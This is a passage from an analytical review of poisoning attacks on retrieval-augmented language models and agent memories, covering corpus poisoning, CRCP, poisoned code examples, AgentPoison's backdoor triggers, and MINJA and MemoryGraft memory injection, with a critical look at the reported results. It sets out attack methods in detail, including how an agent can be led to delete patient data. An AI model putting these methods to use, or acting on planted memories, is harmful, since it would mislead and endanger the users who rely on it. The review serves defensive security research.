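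| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

A single passage reached most queries only with Contriever, the only retriever tested that was trained without matched pairs of questions and passages. The others needed many more, but 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, reached at least half of the queries with every retriever. On MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, a single passage reached 75.2% of queries with Contriever and at most 2.4% with the others.

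*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that the attacker needs a large sample of queries, and NQ supplied 132,803 of them. The queries didn't have to come from the victim's own users. Passages from a set of fifty made from NQ queries were also retrieved for 94.1% of questions about finance and 69.6% of queries in a collection of arguments.

Knowing the retriever mattered much more. Passages made for Contriever worked on fewer than 0.5% of queries with Contriever-ms, a further-trained version of the same model, and on none with retrievers from other families. They also failed completely against BM25, which scores passages by the words they share with the query. An attack designed for BM25 did no better, because it produced passages that only repeated a common word. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025) later presented a black-box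 search called DIGA, so an attacker may not always need the retriever's parameters.

The attack also requires a retrieved passage to change the model's answer, and these passages are mostly strings of unrelated words. When Zou and colleagues used Zhong's method for their own target questions, the resulting texts made up 99% of the retrieved texts on NQ but produced the attacker's answer only 1% of the time. Zhong and colleagues tried fixing a false claim at the start of each passage and optimising the rest. With Contriever, one such passage was retrieved for 11.7% of queries and a set of ten for 59.6%, well below the rates for passages without a false claim.

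That loss would not arise in a demonstration pool where the retriever reads only the inputs, because the attacker could put the message in the output. But the model would then see a meaningless input paired with a false output, and it is unclear whether it would apply that output to a normal query. The study by Yu and colleagues suggests it might not, since unrelated news sentences did little harm there, although those sentences were not chosen to mislead.

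### Vectors that win by being long

The one-passage result depends on how the retriever measures similarity. Averaging the inner products over all queries gives the same result as taking the inner product with the average query vector $\bar{q}$:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(a) = \bar{q} \cdot E_P(a) = \lVert \bar{q} \rVert \, \lVert E_P(a) \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the average query and the planted text. The attacker can raise the score by reducing the angle or by making the vector $E_P(a)$ longer. No text can point in the same direction as many different queries, so length is what lets one text beat clean passages for all of them.

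Suppose a retriever ranks entries by inner product, and two queries have embeddings at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each query has a matching clean entry whose embedding has length 1 and scores 0.95. A planted text with its embedding at (0.71, 0.71) scores 0.71 for both queries and loses to the clean entries. If the attacker doubles the embedding's length, the planted text scores 1.42 for both and wins. Under cosine similarity, which ignores length, it would still score 0.71 and lose.

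Zhong and colleagues found that their passages for Contriever had unusually long vectors. Capping vector length at 1.75 reduced the success rate of 50 passages on NQ from 99.4% to 0.6%, and using cosine similarity reduced it to zero. The paper doesn't make clear whether they optimised new passages for these settings. An attacker who expected cosine similarity could aim each passage at a narrower group of queries, but would probably need more passages.

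PoisonedRAG doesn't rely on length in this way. With cosine similarity, the black-box version succeeded on 99% of questions in NQ, 100% in HotpotQA and 93% in MS-MARCO. Zou and colleagues' optimised white-box texts lost some places on MS-MARCO, where success fell from 90% to 83%.

The claim that one entry can be selected for most queries is based on a single retriever that uses the inner product. Systems that retrieve demonstrations often use cosine similarity instead, so the claim shouldn't be applied to demonstration pools in general. There is much better evidence, across retrievers and similarity measures, that an entry can win selection by imitating an expected query.

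### Chunking and reranking

Many document systems do more than compare one query vector with one vector per document. They split documents into chunks, retrieve the chunks closest to the query, and pass them to a reranker, a second model that reads the query and each chunk together and reorders the chunks. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how older attacks perform under simple retrieval and under this fuller pipeline. The table gives the range of attack success rates, in per cent, across three datasets and six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

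| Attack | Retrieval only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 84–93 | 12–17 |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94 | 14–24 |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96 | 27–37 |
| CRCP, the study's own method | 90–96 | 89–96 |

Nie and colleagues attribute the collapse to attackers optimising whole documents while the system selects chunks. A document can match the query as a whole even if each of its chunks matches poorly. They measured this by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the query by the whole document's. With 128-character chunks, the median ratio was between 0.30 and 0.34 for the three older attacks and 0.81 for CRCP. The reranker is a further obstacle because it ranks passages higher when they read coherently and answer the question by themselves.

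CRCP addresses both problems. It starts with a passage in which a language model answers the target question falsely, then changes tokens to jointly improve the passage's similarity to the query, its reranker score, the coherence within each chunk, and its stability when the chunk boundaries move. It repeats this for several chunk sizes because the attacker doesn't know which size the victim uses. In the main setting, the attacker has open models of the same type as the victim's retriever and reranker. CRCP's success rate stayed above 70% in the hardest chunking condition.

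When Nie and colleagues removed parts of the method, GPT-4o's rate on NQ dropped from 92.2% to 55.8% without the reranker's score, to 43.4% without coherence, and to 14.2% with retrieval similarity as the only objective. In the text, they call the reranker's score the most important component and put the loss from removing coherence at 19 points, but these figures give a loss of 49 points, the largest for any single component.

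The collapse of PoisonedRAG also calls for some caution. The main comparison adds chunking and reranking together, so it doesn't separate their effects. The original PoisonedRAG texts consisted of a question and about 30 words, or roughly 200 characters, and would fit whole into a 256-character chunk. Yet Nie and colleagues' figures imply that the best chunk kept only about 71% of the similarity even at 512 characters, which suggests that they tested longer documents. A reranker might also be expected to favour a short text that opens with the user's exact question and then answers it.

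Chunking matters much less for demonstrations. An average SST2 review would fit in the smallest chunk in the study. Developers also have reason to store each example whole, because splitting it could separate the input from its output. Long examples, such as complete functions in a program, might be an exception.

Demonstrations can be reranked, just as documents can. If the reranker scores only the input, an entry that closely imitates the query should keep its high rank. If it also scores the output, an obviously wrong output could get the entry dropped, so the attacker would need one that looks plausible. A later section covers how much protection this offers.

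### From stated facts to examples

Findings about retrieval apply to demonstrations better than attack success rates do. A retriever compares vectors, so the same methods can bring either a passage or an example's input close to a query. But the model uses the two kinds of text differently. A false passage contains a claim about the question's subject, and in PoisonedRAG up to five passages supported the same false answer. A demonstration only shows that an earlier input received a certain output, so the model has to infer a rule from it or copy the output.

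If a new query is almost identical to the planted input, a model that copies the paired answer would give the attacker's answer. But the copying effect that Lyu and colleagues described was inconsistent for inputs that were only similar. A single question paired with a false answer may affect only close rewordings of that question, whereas a false passage about a company's bankruptcy could affect many questions about its finances.

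Demonstrations can do more harm when the model is supposed to reuse the form of their outputs. A programmer's request rarely matches a stored one exactly, but the model's code may still follow the structure of the retrieved example, including its flaws.

No published experiment appears to repeat the PoisonedRAG comparison with question-and-answer demonstrations in place of passages, or to plant Zhong-style inputs in a demonstration pool for queries without a trigger. ICLAttack and DICE don't fill this gap, because in both, the attacker controls which demonstrations reach the prompt.

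### Tests on retrieved code examples

The closest direct tests use systems that retrieve existing code to help a model write new code. For *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025), Lin, Chen and colleagues collected about 12,000 functions in C, C++, Java and Python, each in a secure and a vulnerable version. The clean pool held the secure versions, and the attacker added vulnerable ones without rewriting them.

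When the attacker knew the request, they added the vulnerable functions most similar to it to the pool. With a single poisoned example, about 48% of the code from CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, was vulnerable. When the attacker didn't know the requests, they chose representative functions from clusters of common code. Even when they added about 2,400 functions, equal to 20% of the pool, only about 36% of CodeLlama's output was vulnerable.

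Models also write insecure code without poisoned examples, so the 48% doesn't measure the increase caused by the attack. In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) cite an earlier study in which 62% of C programs from language models were vulnerable under neutral prompts. They use a stricter standard for their own attack, counting it as successful only if the system retrieves the planted example and the new code contains the specific weakness the attacker chose. Even so, some of those weaknesses might have appeared without the attack.

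The attacker in Gadey and colleagues' study starts with secure code for a task that users are likely to request, introduces a flaw while keeping the code's purpose and structure, and adds comments that falsely describe it as safe. The attacker has no access to the victim's retriever, reranker, model or pool. The researchers made 85 such examples in Java and C, one per task, and added them to 12,053 clean entries, for a poison rate of 0.7%.

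All 85 flawed code examples appeared among the top three results for their matching requests. The attack succeeded in 80% to 93% of cases, depending on which of three models wrote the code. Because retrieval never failed, these rates measure how often the model reproduced the flaw once it had the example. The rates fell to 40% to 71% when a defence called CodeGuarder added security advice to the prompt.

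This is the best evidence that imitation works on a pool of examples, even with only one entry for each expected query. It covers only requests for which the attacker had prepared an entry, and it doesn't test whether being free to choose the output helps the attacker. In both studies the retrieved item is the code itself, so the harmful part can affect its rank. The attackers therefore had to keep the flawed code similar to the request.

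Systems that turn questions into database queries would allow a cleaner test, because the stored question and the stored query are separate. Example selection for this task is already a research subject, as in *Learning Metadata-Agnostic Representations for Text-to-SQL In-Context Example Selection* (2024). An attacker could pair an ordinary question with a valid database query that returns the wrong records. There seems to be no published test of this attack on a retrieved pool. The nearest evidence is the GeoQuery result from Gao, Zhang and colleagues, but its wrong outputs were distributed at random.

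## Can one entry be enough when the query carries a trigger?

One poisoned entry can be retrieved if the query contains a trigger designed to retrieve it, but there is little evidence that one entry is enough to cause harm. In the main study, *AgentPoison*, Chen and colleagues attacked three agents that retrieve past requests and solutions as demonstrations. When they tested a single poisoned entry, it was retrieved 62.0% of the time. That figure probably depends on the system retrieving a single demonstration, and the test didn't measure what the agent did next.

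### How a trigger saves entries

Without a trigger, the attacker has to place entries near queries that other people write. In the earlier example, filling three retrieval slots in each of 200 query regions required 600 entries. A trigger phrase instead moves the queries toward the attacker's entries. If it brings every query that contains it into one region of the embedding space, three entries can fill three slots for all of those queries, whatever their topic. However, the attack no longer affects queries without the trigger.

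*Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that without a trigger, retrieval can depend heavily on the query's topic. In its tests of agent actions, queries close to the attacker's goal retrieved the poisoned memory 94% to 98% of the time, while distant queries retrieved it only 13% to 18% of the time.

The saving applies only to systems that use a retriever, because a trigger can't affect a random draw.

### Who would put the trigger in the query?

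Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a few entries to the agent's memory and inspect the encoder. For each entry, the attacker adds the trigger to an ordinary request and pairs it with a solution that serves the attacker. The victim's query must also contain the trigger, but the paper doesn't explain how it would get there. In the experiments, the researchers themselves added it to the test queries.

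A dishonest user of a shared agent could type the trigger to make the agent do something it would normally avoid, such as deleting another person's records. Someone who controls a prompt template or a browser extension could add the trigger to other people's queries. An attacker could also publish a prompt containing the trigger and wait for people to copy it. For the driving agent, software writes most of the query, which describes the car's speed and surroundings, so the attacker would need access to that software or to the passenger's instructions.

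Most of these routes already give the attacker considerable control. Someone who can add text to a query could try writing a harmful instruction there instead. The advantage of a trigger is that the query looks harmless, because the harmful part is in the memory.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, exclude attackers who can alter queries. They describe triggers as phrases that may occur in a user's query anyway, such as a company's name. The attacker then doesn't need to alter the query, but has less freedom to choose a phrase that moves queries away from clean entries.

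### The four losses

Chen and colleagues search for a trigger that scores well on four measures, called losses because lower values are better. Two of them concern geometry. Let $E$ be the encoder, $t$ the trigger, $Q$ a set of sample queries, and $q \oplus t$ a query with the trigger added (here at any position, not only the end). The attacker sorts ordinary stored requests into $J$ clusters with centres $c_1, \dots, c_J$. The uniqueness loss is

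$$L_{\text{uni}}(t) = -\frac{1}{J\,|Q|} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{q \in Q} \lVert E(q \oplus t) - c_j \rVert$$

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as triggered queries move away from ordinary requests. The compactness loss is the average distance of triggered queries from their own mean, $\bar{E}(t)$:

$$L_{\text{cpt}}(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \lVert E(q \oplus t) - \bar{E}(t) \rVert$$

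Suppose a pool has clean entries at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each its own cluster centre, and two queries are embedded at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). A trigger moves the queries to (−0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The compactness loss stays at 0.14 because the queries are as close together as before, but the uniqueness loss falls from −0.76 to −1.84.

The attacker plants an entry at (−0.7, −0.7), in a part of the space with no clean entries. Its cosine similarity to both triggered queries is 0.99, while no clean entry scores above −0.6. For the same queries without the trigger, the planted entry scores −0.99 and ranks below both clean entries, so the attack should not affect ordinary queries.

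Compactness lets one planted entry serve all the triggered queries. If the trigger scattered them over a wide area, the attacker would need several entries. But the uniqueness loss doesn't guarantee that the region is empty, because it only averages the distances to the clusters, and triggered queries could be far from most clusters and still close to one.

The other two losses concern the model and the wording. The target loss is

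$$L_{\text{tar}}(t) = -\frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} p(a^* \mid q \oplus t, D_q)$$

where $a^*$ is the action the attacker wants and $D_q$ is the set of demonstrations retrieved for the triggered query. The coherence loss is

$$L_{\text{coh}}(t) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_s(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the tokens of the triggered query and $p_s$ is the probability from a small language model, GPT-2. Fluent text has a low coherence loss.

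The attacker minimises $L_{\text{uni}} + \lambda L_{\text{cpt}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of compactness, and keeps the other two losses below fixed thresholds. The paper sets the threshold for the target loss at 0.8, but that loss is always between −1 and 0, so every trigger would pass. Chen and colleagues presumably meant that the target action should have a probability of at least 0.8.

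The search starts with a phrase related to the agent's task and replaces its tokens much as Zhong and colleagues did. It favours fluent replacements among those that improve the geometry, and filters out any that make the target action less likely.

An attacker who can't see the model's probabilities can estimate the target loss by counting how often the target action appears across samples. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially as the required precision increases. Even in the simplest case, their formula gives about 89,000 samples for an estimate within 0.1 with 95% confidence. That many samples is sufficient, but a real attacker might need far fewer.

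### Tests on three agents

The first agent, Agent-Driver, plans a car's movements. The second uses the ReAct method to answer questions from StrategyQA, a dataset that requires several steps of common-sense reasoning. The third, EHRAgent, manages electronic health records. Chen and colleagues tested each agent in four combinations, pairing either GPT-3.5 or a Llama 3 model with a retriever trained either on its own or together with a language model.

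The planted entries for the driving agent were clean-label. The researchers added the trigger to past situations in which stopping was the correct action, on the same principle as ICLAttack. For the other two agents, they changed the outputs.

The table gives averages over the four combinations, in per cent, with the published overall averages in the last row.

| Agent | Poisoned entries | Memory size | Retrieval | Target action, given retrieval | Final effect |
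|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | 23,000 | 81.2 | 80.3 | 57.5 |
| Question answering | 4 | 10,000 | 63.8 | 43.1 | 68.5 |
| Health records | 2 | About 700 | 98.4 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| All three | | | 81.2 | 59.4 | 62.6 |

Chen and colleagues define successful retrieval in two ways. Their formula for the attacker's goal requires at least one retrieved entry to be poisoned, which is the definition given earlier in this reference. For the rates they report, they count a retrieval as successful only if every retrieved entry is poisoned. They chose this stricter definition because some agents filter what they retrieve. Agent-Driver, for example, uses a language model to pick the most relevant experience from those returned.

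The target action for the driving agent is a sudden stop, and the final effect is a planned path that strays too far from the correct one over the next three seconds. For question answering, the target action is a reasoning step that mentions the trigger, and the final effect is a wrong or unhelpful answer. For the health-record agent, the target action is a statement that it will delete a patient's data, and the final effect is the deletion command.

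Optimising the trigger improved retrieval. BadChain, an earlier attack whose triggers aren't optimised for retrieval, averaged 27% retrieval success on the same agents, and the method of Zhong and colleagues averaged 58%. The attack's final success rate rose less, from 42% with BadChain to 63% with AgentPoison.

### Checking the headline claims

The abstract claims a success rate of over 80% for each agent. That figure refers to retrieval, and the question-answering agent averaged only 63.8%. The abstract also claims a poison rate below 0.1% and a loss of at most 1% on ordinary queries, but neither claim holds in every case.

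The poison rate was 0.09% for driving and 0.04% for question answering, but 0.29% for health records (two entries among 700). EHRAgent's memory originally held four experiences, and Chen and colleagues enlarged it because nearly every attack they tried worked on a memory that small. The health-record result is therefore better evidence about how few poisoned entries are needed than about how low the poison rate can be.

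The reported average loss of accuracy on ordinary queries is 0.74 points. Accuracy fell in seven of the twelve combinations, rose in four and stayed the same in one. Averaging all twelve gives a loss of 0.03 points, and the reported figure can be reproduced only by counting the gains as zero. The largest loss was from 51.0% to 47.0%, for the question-answering agent with Llama 3 and the jointly trained retriever.

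### How much of the final effect came from the poison?

Retrieval and the target action both occurred in about 49% of runs, calculated by multiplying their rates in each combination and averaging the results. The final effect occurred in 62.6% of runs, so it must often have occurred when full retrieval, the target action, or both were missing. The earlier estimate that the model followed the poison in about 77% of successful retrievals was therefore too high. The directly measured rate of target actions was 59.4%.

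In question answering, the final-effect rate appears to count ordinary mistakes. The best evidence is BadChain's failure with Llama 3 and the jointly trained retriever. The attack achieved full retrieval for 1.2% of questions and never produced the target action, yet its final-effect rate was 45.1%. Without an attack, the agent answered only 51.0% of questions correctly, so about as many answers would have been wrong anyway.

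Without an attack, the question-answering agent was wrong on 43.8% of questions on average. AgentPoison's final-effect rate was 68.5%, which is 24.7 points higher. If the attack never turned a wrong answer into a right one, it changed about 44% of the answers that would have been correct into wrong ones. The trigger's wording may have caused some of these errors by itself.

Ordinary failures explain the health-record results less well. With Llama 3 and the jointly trained retriever, retrieval succeeded in 96.7% of runs, and only 7.7% of those led to the target action. Yet the final effect occurred in 68.9% of runs. Under a different attack, the same agent failed most ordinary requests, but the final-effect rate was only 8.2%. The model may have copied the deletion command without first writing the sentence that counts as the target action.

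A control with the trigger in the query and a clean memory would help to settle this. The ICLAttack study included such a control, but Chen and colleagues report none.

When the question-answering and health-record agents retrieved poisoned entries, they took the target action 79% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 18% of the time with Llama 3 70B. The retriever ranked the poisoned entries highly with both models, so most of the difference came from how the models used them.

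### What the one-entry test measured

The introduction to *AgentPoison* claims a high success rate with one poisoned entry and a one-token trigger, but the reported experiments tested these conditions only separately. Retrieval succeeded 62.0% of the time with one poisoned entry and a four-token trigger, and 79.0% of the time with 32 poisoned entries and a one-token trigger.

The 62.0% is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of entries retrieved. If every retrieved entry must be poisoned and the memory contains only one poisoned entry, a system that retrieves two or more can't meet the criterion. So either the agent retrieved only one entry, or the researchers used a looser criterion in this test. By the same reasoning, the health-record agent must have retrieved at most two entries in the main experiment, and the question-answering agent at most four.

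This test measured only retrieval and accuracy on ordinary queries, so it provides little evidence about how often one entry would make an agent act dangerously. The one-entry result also probably applies only to the driving agent, because accuracy stayed at or above 90%, a level that no other agent reached in the main experiment.

In a system that retrieves five demonstrations, a single poisoned entry could take one place and clean entries would fill the other four. Those clean entries might counteract it less than usual. If the trigger has moved the query into an empty region of the embedding space, the nearest clean entries may have little to do with what the user asked. It is not known how often one poisoned demonstration would override the other four under these conditions.

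### Which losses mattered

Chen and colleagues removed each loss in turn, using GPT-3.5 and the separately trained retriever. The table gives retrieval success and accuracy on ordinary queries as percentages.

| Losses used | Driving: retrieval | Driving: accuracy | Questions: retrieval | Questions: accuracy | Health: retrieval | Health: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 80.0 | 91.1 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 98.9 | 72.9 |
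| No uniqueness | 57.4 | 87.8 | 25.5 | 57.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| No compactness | 63.0 | 90.1 | 38.6 | 62.8 | 82.0 | 72.5 |
| No target | 81.3 | 91.3 | 57.1 | 62.0 | 90.2 | 75.4 |
| No coherence | 83.5 | 91.5 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 95.4 | 77.0 |

Uniqueness mattered most for retrieval on all three agents, followed by compactness. This supports the geometric explanation. Uniqueness also did the most to protect ordinary queries, although the paper attributes this protection mainly to compactness.

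The target loss contributed little. Without it, the rate of target actions after successful retrieval fell by 6.7 points for the driving agent and by less than two points for the other agents. The final effect on the health-record agent rose from 58.3% to 83.6%. An attacker may therefore not need access to the language model, as long as they can inspect an encoder.

The coherence loss made the trigger slightly less effective in most cases but less conspicuous. Removing this loss raised the average perplexity of triggered driving queries from 14.8 to 36.6.

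### Altered triggers, rephrasing and perplexity filters

The attack can work even when the query doesn't contain the exact trigger. Chen and colleagues kept the poisoned entries unchanged and altered the trigger in the query by inserting three random letters, inserting a word, or rephrasing it. The driving agent's retrieval of poisoned entries fell from 80.0% to 46.9% with the letters, 78.4% with the word, and 66.0% with rephrasing. The health-record agent still retrieved poisoned entries at least 85% of the time.

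The question-answering results are less reliable. Retrieval was between 84.9% and 92.9% with the altered triggers, well above the 65.5% with the intact one. Accuracy on ordinary queries was also about 14 to 16 points lower than in the main experiment, although changing a trigger can't affect queries that don't contain it. These runs probably used a different set-up.

Chen and colleagues conclude that AgentPoison withstands a defence that rephrases the whole query. In support, the main text reports that the final effect still occurred in 50.0% of driving runs and 62.0% of question-answering runs. The appendix adds the health-record agent, where rephrasing cut retrieval of poisoned entries from 98.9% to 34.0% and the final effect from 58.3% to 17.0%, with no loss of accuracy. The health-record trigger had only two tokens, so rephrasing may have removed it more easily.

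A perplexity filter on queries reduced the final effect on the driving agent from 56.8% to 47.2%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary queries from 91.1% to 74.0%, which would be a serious drawback. The filter didn't reduce the final effect on the other two agents. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentPoison on document retrieval and found that paraphrasing reduced its success from 99% to 48%, while a perplexity filter had no effect.

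### Triggers made for a different encoder

The attacker may not know which encoder the victim uses. Chen and colleagues made triggers with each of five open encoders, tried them on the others, and also tested an OpenAI encoder available only through an API. They report that the triggers generally transferred well, and best between encoders trained in similar ways. They suggest that a region empty for one encoder is likely to be empty for another trained on similar data.

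Zhong and colleagues' passages transferred very poorly by comparison. One difference is that an AgentPoison entry and a triggered query contain the same phrase, so any encoder that responds to shared wording will place them somewhat closer together, even if the trigger wasn't optimised for that encoder.

*SilentRetrieval* (2026), which tested a related attack, gives some idea of how much less often poison might be retrieved when the target uses a different retriever. Poison made with Contriever appeared in the top ten results for 84.6% of queries with Contriever and for 57.2% to 72.8% with five other retrievers, two of them commercial. These figures are only a rough guide to AgentPoison because the attack targeted document retrieval.

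### Tests on later models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the AgentPoison attack on agents that used seven newer models. For comparison, they adapted the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which imitates an expected query and needs no trigger. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of queries that produced the attacker's intended result.

| Model | AgentPoison | Adapted PoisonedRAG |
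|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49 | 42 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59 | 67 |
| Hunyuan-Lite | 26 | 66 |

AgentPoison averaged 39%, while the simpler attack averaged 47% and did better on five of the seven models. The comparison is rough because the simpler attack targets a known query, while AgentPoison has to work on any query with the trigger. AgentPoison's success also varied widely between models. Under attack, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent gave the correct answer only 37% of the time, so the 4% for that model doesn't mean that the agent worked normally. Some of its other answers may have been ordinary errors. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may respond differently.

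The same benchmark casts doubt on how empty the trigger's region is. Zhang and colleagues used AgentPoison to make a question-answering system refuse any query that contained the trigger. On NQ, with five passages retrieved per query, this worked 99% of the time. When they added more texts that gave correct answers to the test questions, success fell to 5% with a medium expansion of the collection and 3% with a large one. On HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, it fell from 100% to between 1% and 3%.

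The poison failed at retrieval because the new texts were similar enough to the questions to outrank it. The trigger had apparently not moved the queries far enough from those texts. A demonstration pool often holds many entries that resemble each query, so it is more like the enlarged collections than the original ones. But AgentPoison reached 81.2% retrieval in a memory of 23,000 driving experiences, with a trigger tuned to that memory. The attacker may need to know roughly what the pool contains and to make a new trigger if it changes.

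In conversations, when the system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue, it retrieved none of AgentPoison's entries with any of seven models. The reported success rates were still between 29% and 72%. Since no poison reached the prompt, the refusals counted as successes must have had other causes. Ordinary errors create a similar problem in Chen and colleagues' question-answering results.

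All of these tests let the attacker write directly to the pool. *MemPoison* (2026) adapts AgentPoison to agents that the attacker can reach only through conversation, so the attack can work only if the agent keeps both the trigger and the harmful content when it decides what to remember. Yang and colleagues also start from a single poisoned observation, which five different memory systems may store, rewrite or discard.

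## What changes when an agent fills its own pool?

When an agent stores its past work and reuses it as demonstrations, an attacker no longer needs write access to the pool, because the agent can write the poisoned entry itself. One poisoned entry can also lead to others, since any task the agent does under its influence may become a new record. Experiments have confirmed both effects, but most began with an empty or very small memory, and the attacks usually weakened once the memory held many ordinary records.

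### The write and retrieve loop

An agent with a long-term memory does each task with records of similar past tasks as demonstrations, and then stores the result as a new record. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, write the last step as

$$M \leftarrow M \cup \{(q, R_q)\}$$

where $M$ is the memory, $q$ is the request and $R_q$ is the reasoning and actions that the agent produced. In their set-up, the agent adds the pair only if the task appears to have succeeded.

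Every clean entry that a developer adds to an ordinary pool lowers the poison rate. When an agent stores its own completed tasks, the number of poisoned records can grow with the pool, because each task in which it follows a poisoned record adds another. Suppose a memory holds 100 records, one of them poisoned, and the agent then completes 1,000 tasks and stores them all. If it never follows the poisoned record, the poison rate falls to 1 in 1,100, or 0.09%. If it follows poisoned records in 20% of the tasks, the memory ends up with 201 of them, a rate of 18%. Deleting the original record would then leave the other 200.

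Errors can spread this way without an attacker. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested the health-record and driving agents that Chen and colleagues had attacked in *AgentPoison*, along with an agent that identifies attacks on computer networks. When a request closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output. This makes good records useful, but it also makes the agent repeat bad ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, completed correctly under four storage rules.

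| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every task was worse than storing nothing, though only slightly for the network agent. The two filters left the driving agent with almost the same number of records (1,161 and 1,178), but its success rate was 14 points higher with the stricter filter. The quality of the records therefore mattered more than their number. The last row is a best case, because an agent in real use has no list of correct answers to check against.

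### Poisoning a shared memory with ordinary queries

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presented MINJA, an attack by someone who can only send queries and read the answers. The attacker chooses a term that another user's queries will contain, such as a patient's ID number, and tries to make the agent answer those queries with a different patient's data. The term works like the trigger in AgentPoison, except that the victim supplies it in ordinary queries.

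An agent wouldn't normally confuse the two patients, so the attacker's first queries include a false explanation for the switch, and the agent stores its answers. Later queries include less of the explanation, and the agent fills in the rest by following its earlier records. The last record pairs an ordinary question with the false explanation, so the record can rank highly when the victim asks something similar.

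Dong and colleagues tested the attack with nine pairs of terms in each set-up. The attack success rate is the share of the victim's queries for which the agent's response contained the attacker's intended reasoning.

| Agent and data | Model | Clean records at the start | Ordinary queries | Attack queries | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 4 | 50 | 15 | 57.0% |
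| Health records, eICU | GPT-4 | 4 | 50 | 15 | 90.0% |
| Web shopping | GPT-4 | 0 | 50 | 15 | 77.4% |
| Web shopping | GPT-4o | 0 | 50 | 15 | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 0 | 30 | 10 | 68.9% |

On average, the agent wrote the attacker's intended record for 98.2% of the attack queries, but later produced the intended reasoning for only 76.8% of the victims' queries.

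The poison rate in these memories was very high. With one poisoned record per attack query, the health-record agent's memory would be about 22% poisoned. Each attack query also went through several versions, and if the agent stored them all, more than half of its memory was poisoned. Even on multiple-choice questions without the attacker's term, an average of about 1.8 of the five retrieved demonstrations were poisoned, and accuracy fell by 10 points.

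More ordinary records weakened the attack mainly in one set-up. As the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1% for the three pairs of terms in this test. The rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU and hardly changed on web shopping with GPT-4o. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar across patients, so clean records compete more strongly for selection. A shared memory in regular use might hold thousands of records, far more than they tested.

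The shopping agent stored only tasks that satisfied the user. This check offers little protection here, because the attacker is the user and can approve their own records.

MINJA also depends on all users sharing one memory. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker's queries poison only the attacker's own memory. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over someone else's account, but that requires much more than the ability to send queries.

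### Records that look like past successes

Srivastava and He's attack, MemoryGraft, exploits the agent's tendency to imitate what worked before. The poisoned records describe unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as methods that had proved safe. The records contain no trigger and don't refer to a particular user, so the agent can retrieve them for any similar request.

The attacker supplies a document containing code, such as the introductory file of a software project. When the agent reads the document and runs the code, the code writes the records to the agent's memory, so the attacker doesn't need direct write access. However, an attacker who can get an agent to run code from an untrusted document could often do harm immediately. The main advantage of using memory is that the effect lasts into later sessions.

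Srivastava and He tested MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent, with GPT-4o. Its memory held 110 records, of which 10 (9.1%) were poisoned. For each request, the agent combined the three best matches by BM25 with the three best by embedding similarity. Over 12 test requests it retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned.

Retrieval thus returned about five times as many poisoned records as random selection would have. Part of this difference probably comes from the test requests. The researchers wrote all 12 themselves, and several cover topics that also appear among the poisoned records, such as checking data formats and anonymising records. A larger sample of real requests might give a much lower figure.

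The experiment measured only retrieval. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often. Of the two conditions for a successful attack, MemoryGraft provides evidence about selection and almost none about the effect on the model.

### One poisoned tool result in five memory systems

Yang and colleagues measured both conditions, and did so with current models. Their benchmark, MemoryDojo, represents memory with two operations:

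$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Before session $t$, the read operation $\rho$ uses the request $x_t$ to retrieve context $c_t$ from the memory built by earlier sessions. When the session ends, the write operation $U$ updates the memory with $\tau_t$, the session's full record. $U$ may copy the session, extract facts from it, or merge it with older entries, so the stored text can differ greatly from what the agent read.

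The attacker adds text to one tool result, normally in the first session. Every later session starts with a fresh prompt, so the text can affect it only through memory. The benchmark also leaves retrieved memories out of the record it writes, so a poisoned entry can multiply only if the agent acts on the poison or repeats it, not just because the agent retrieved it.

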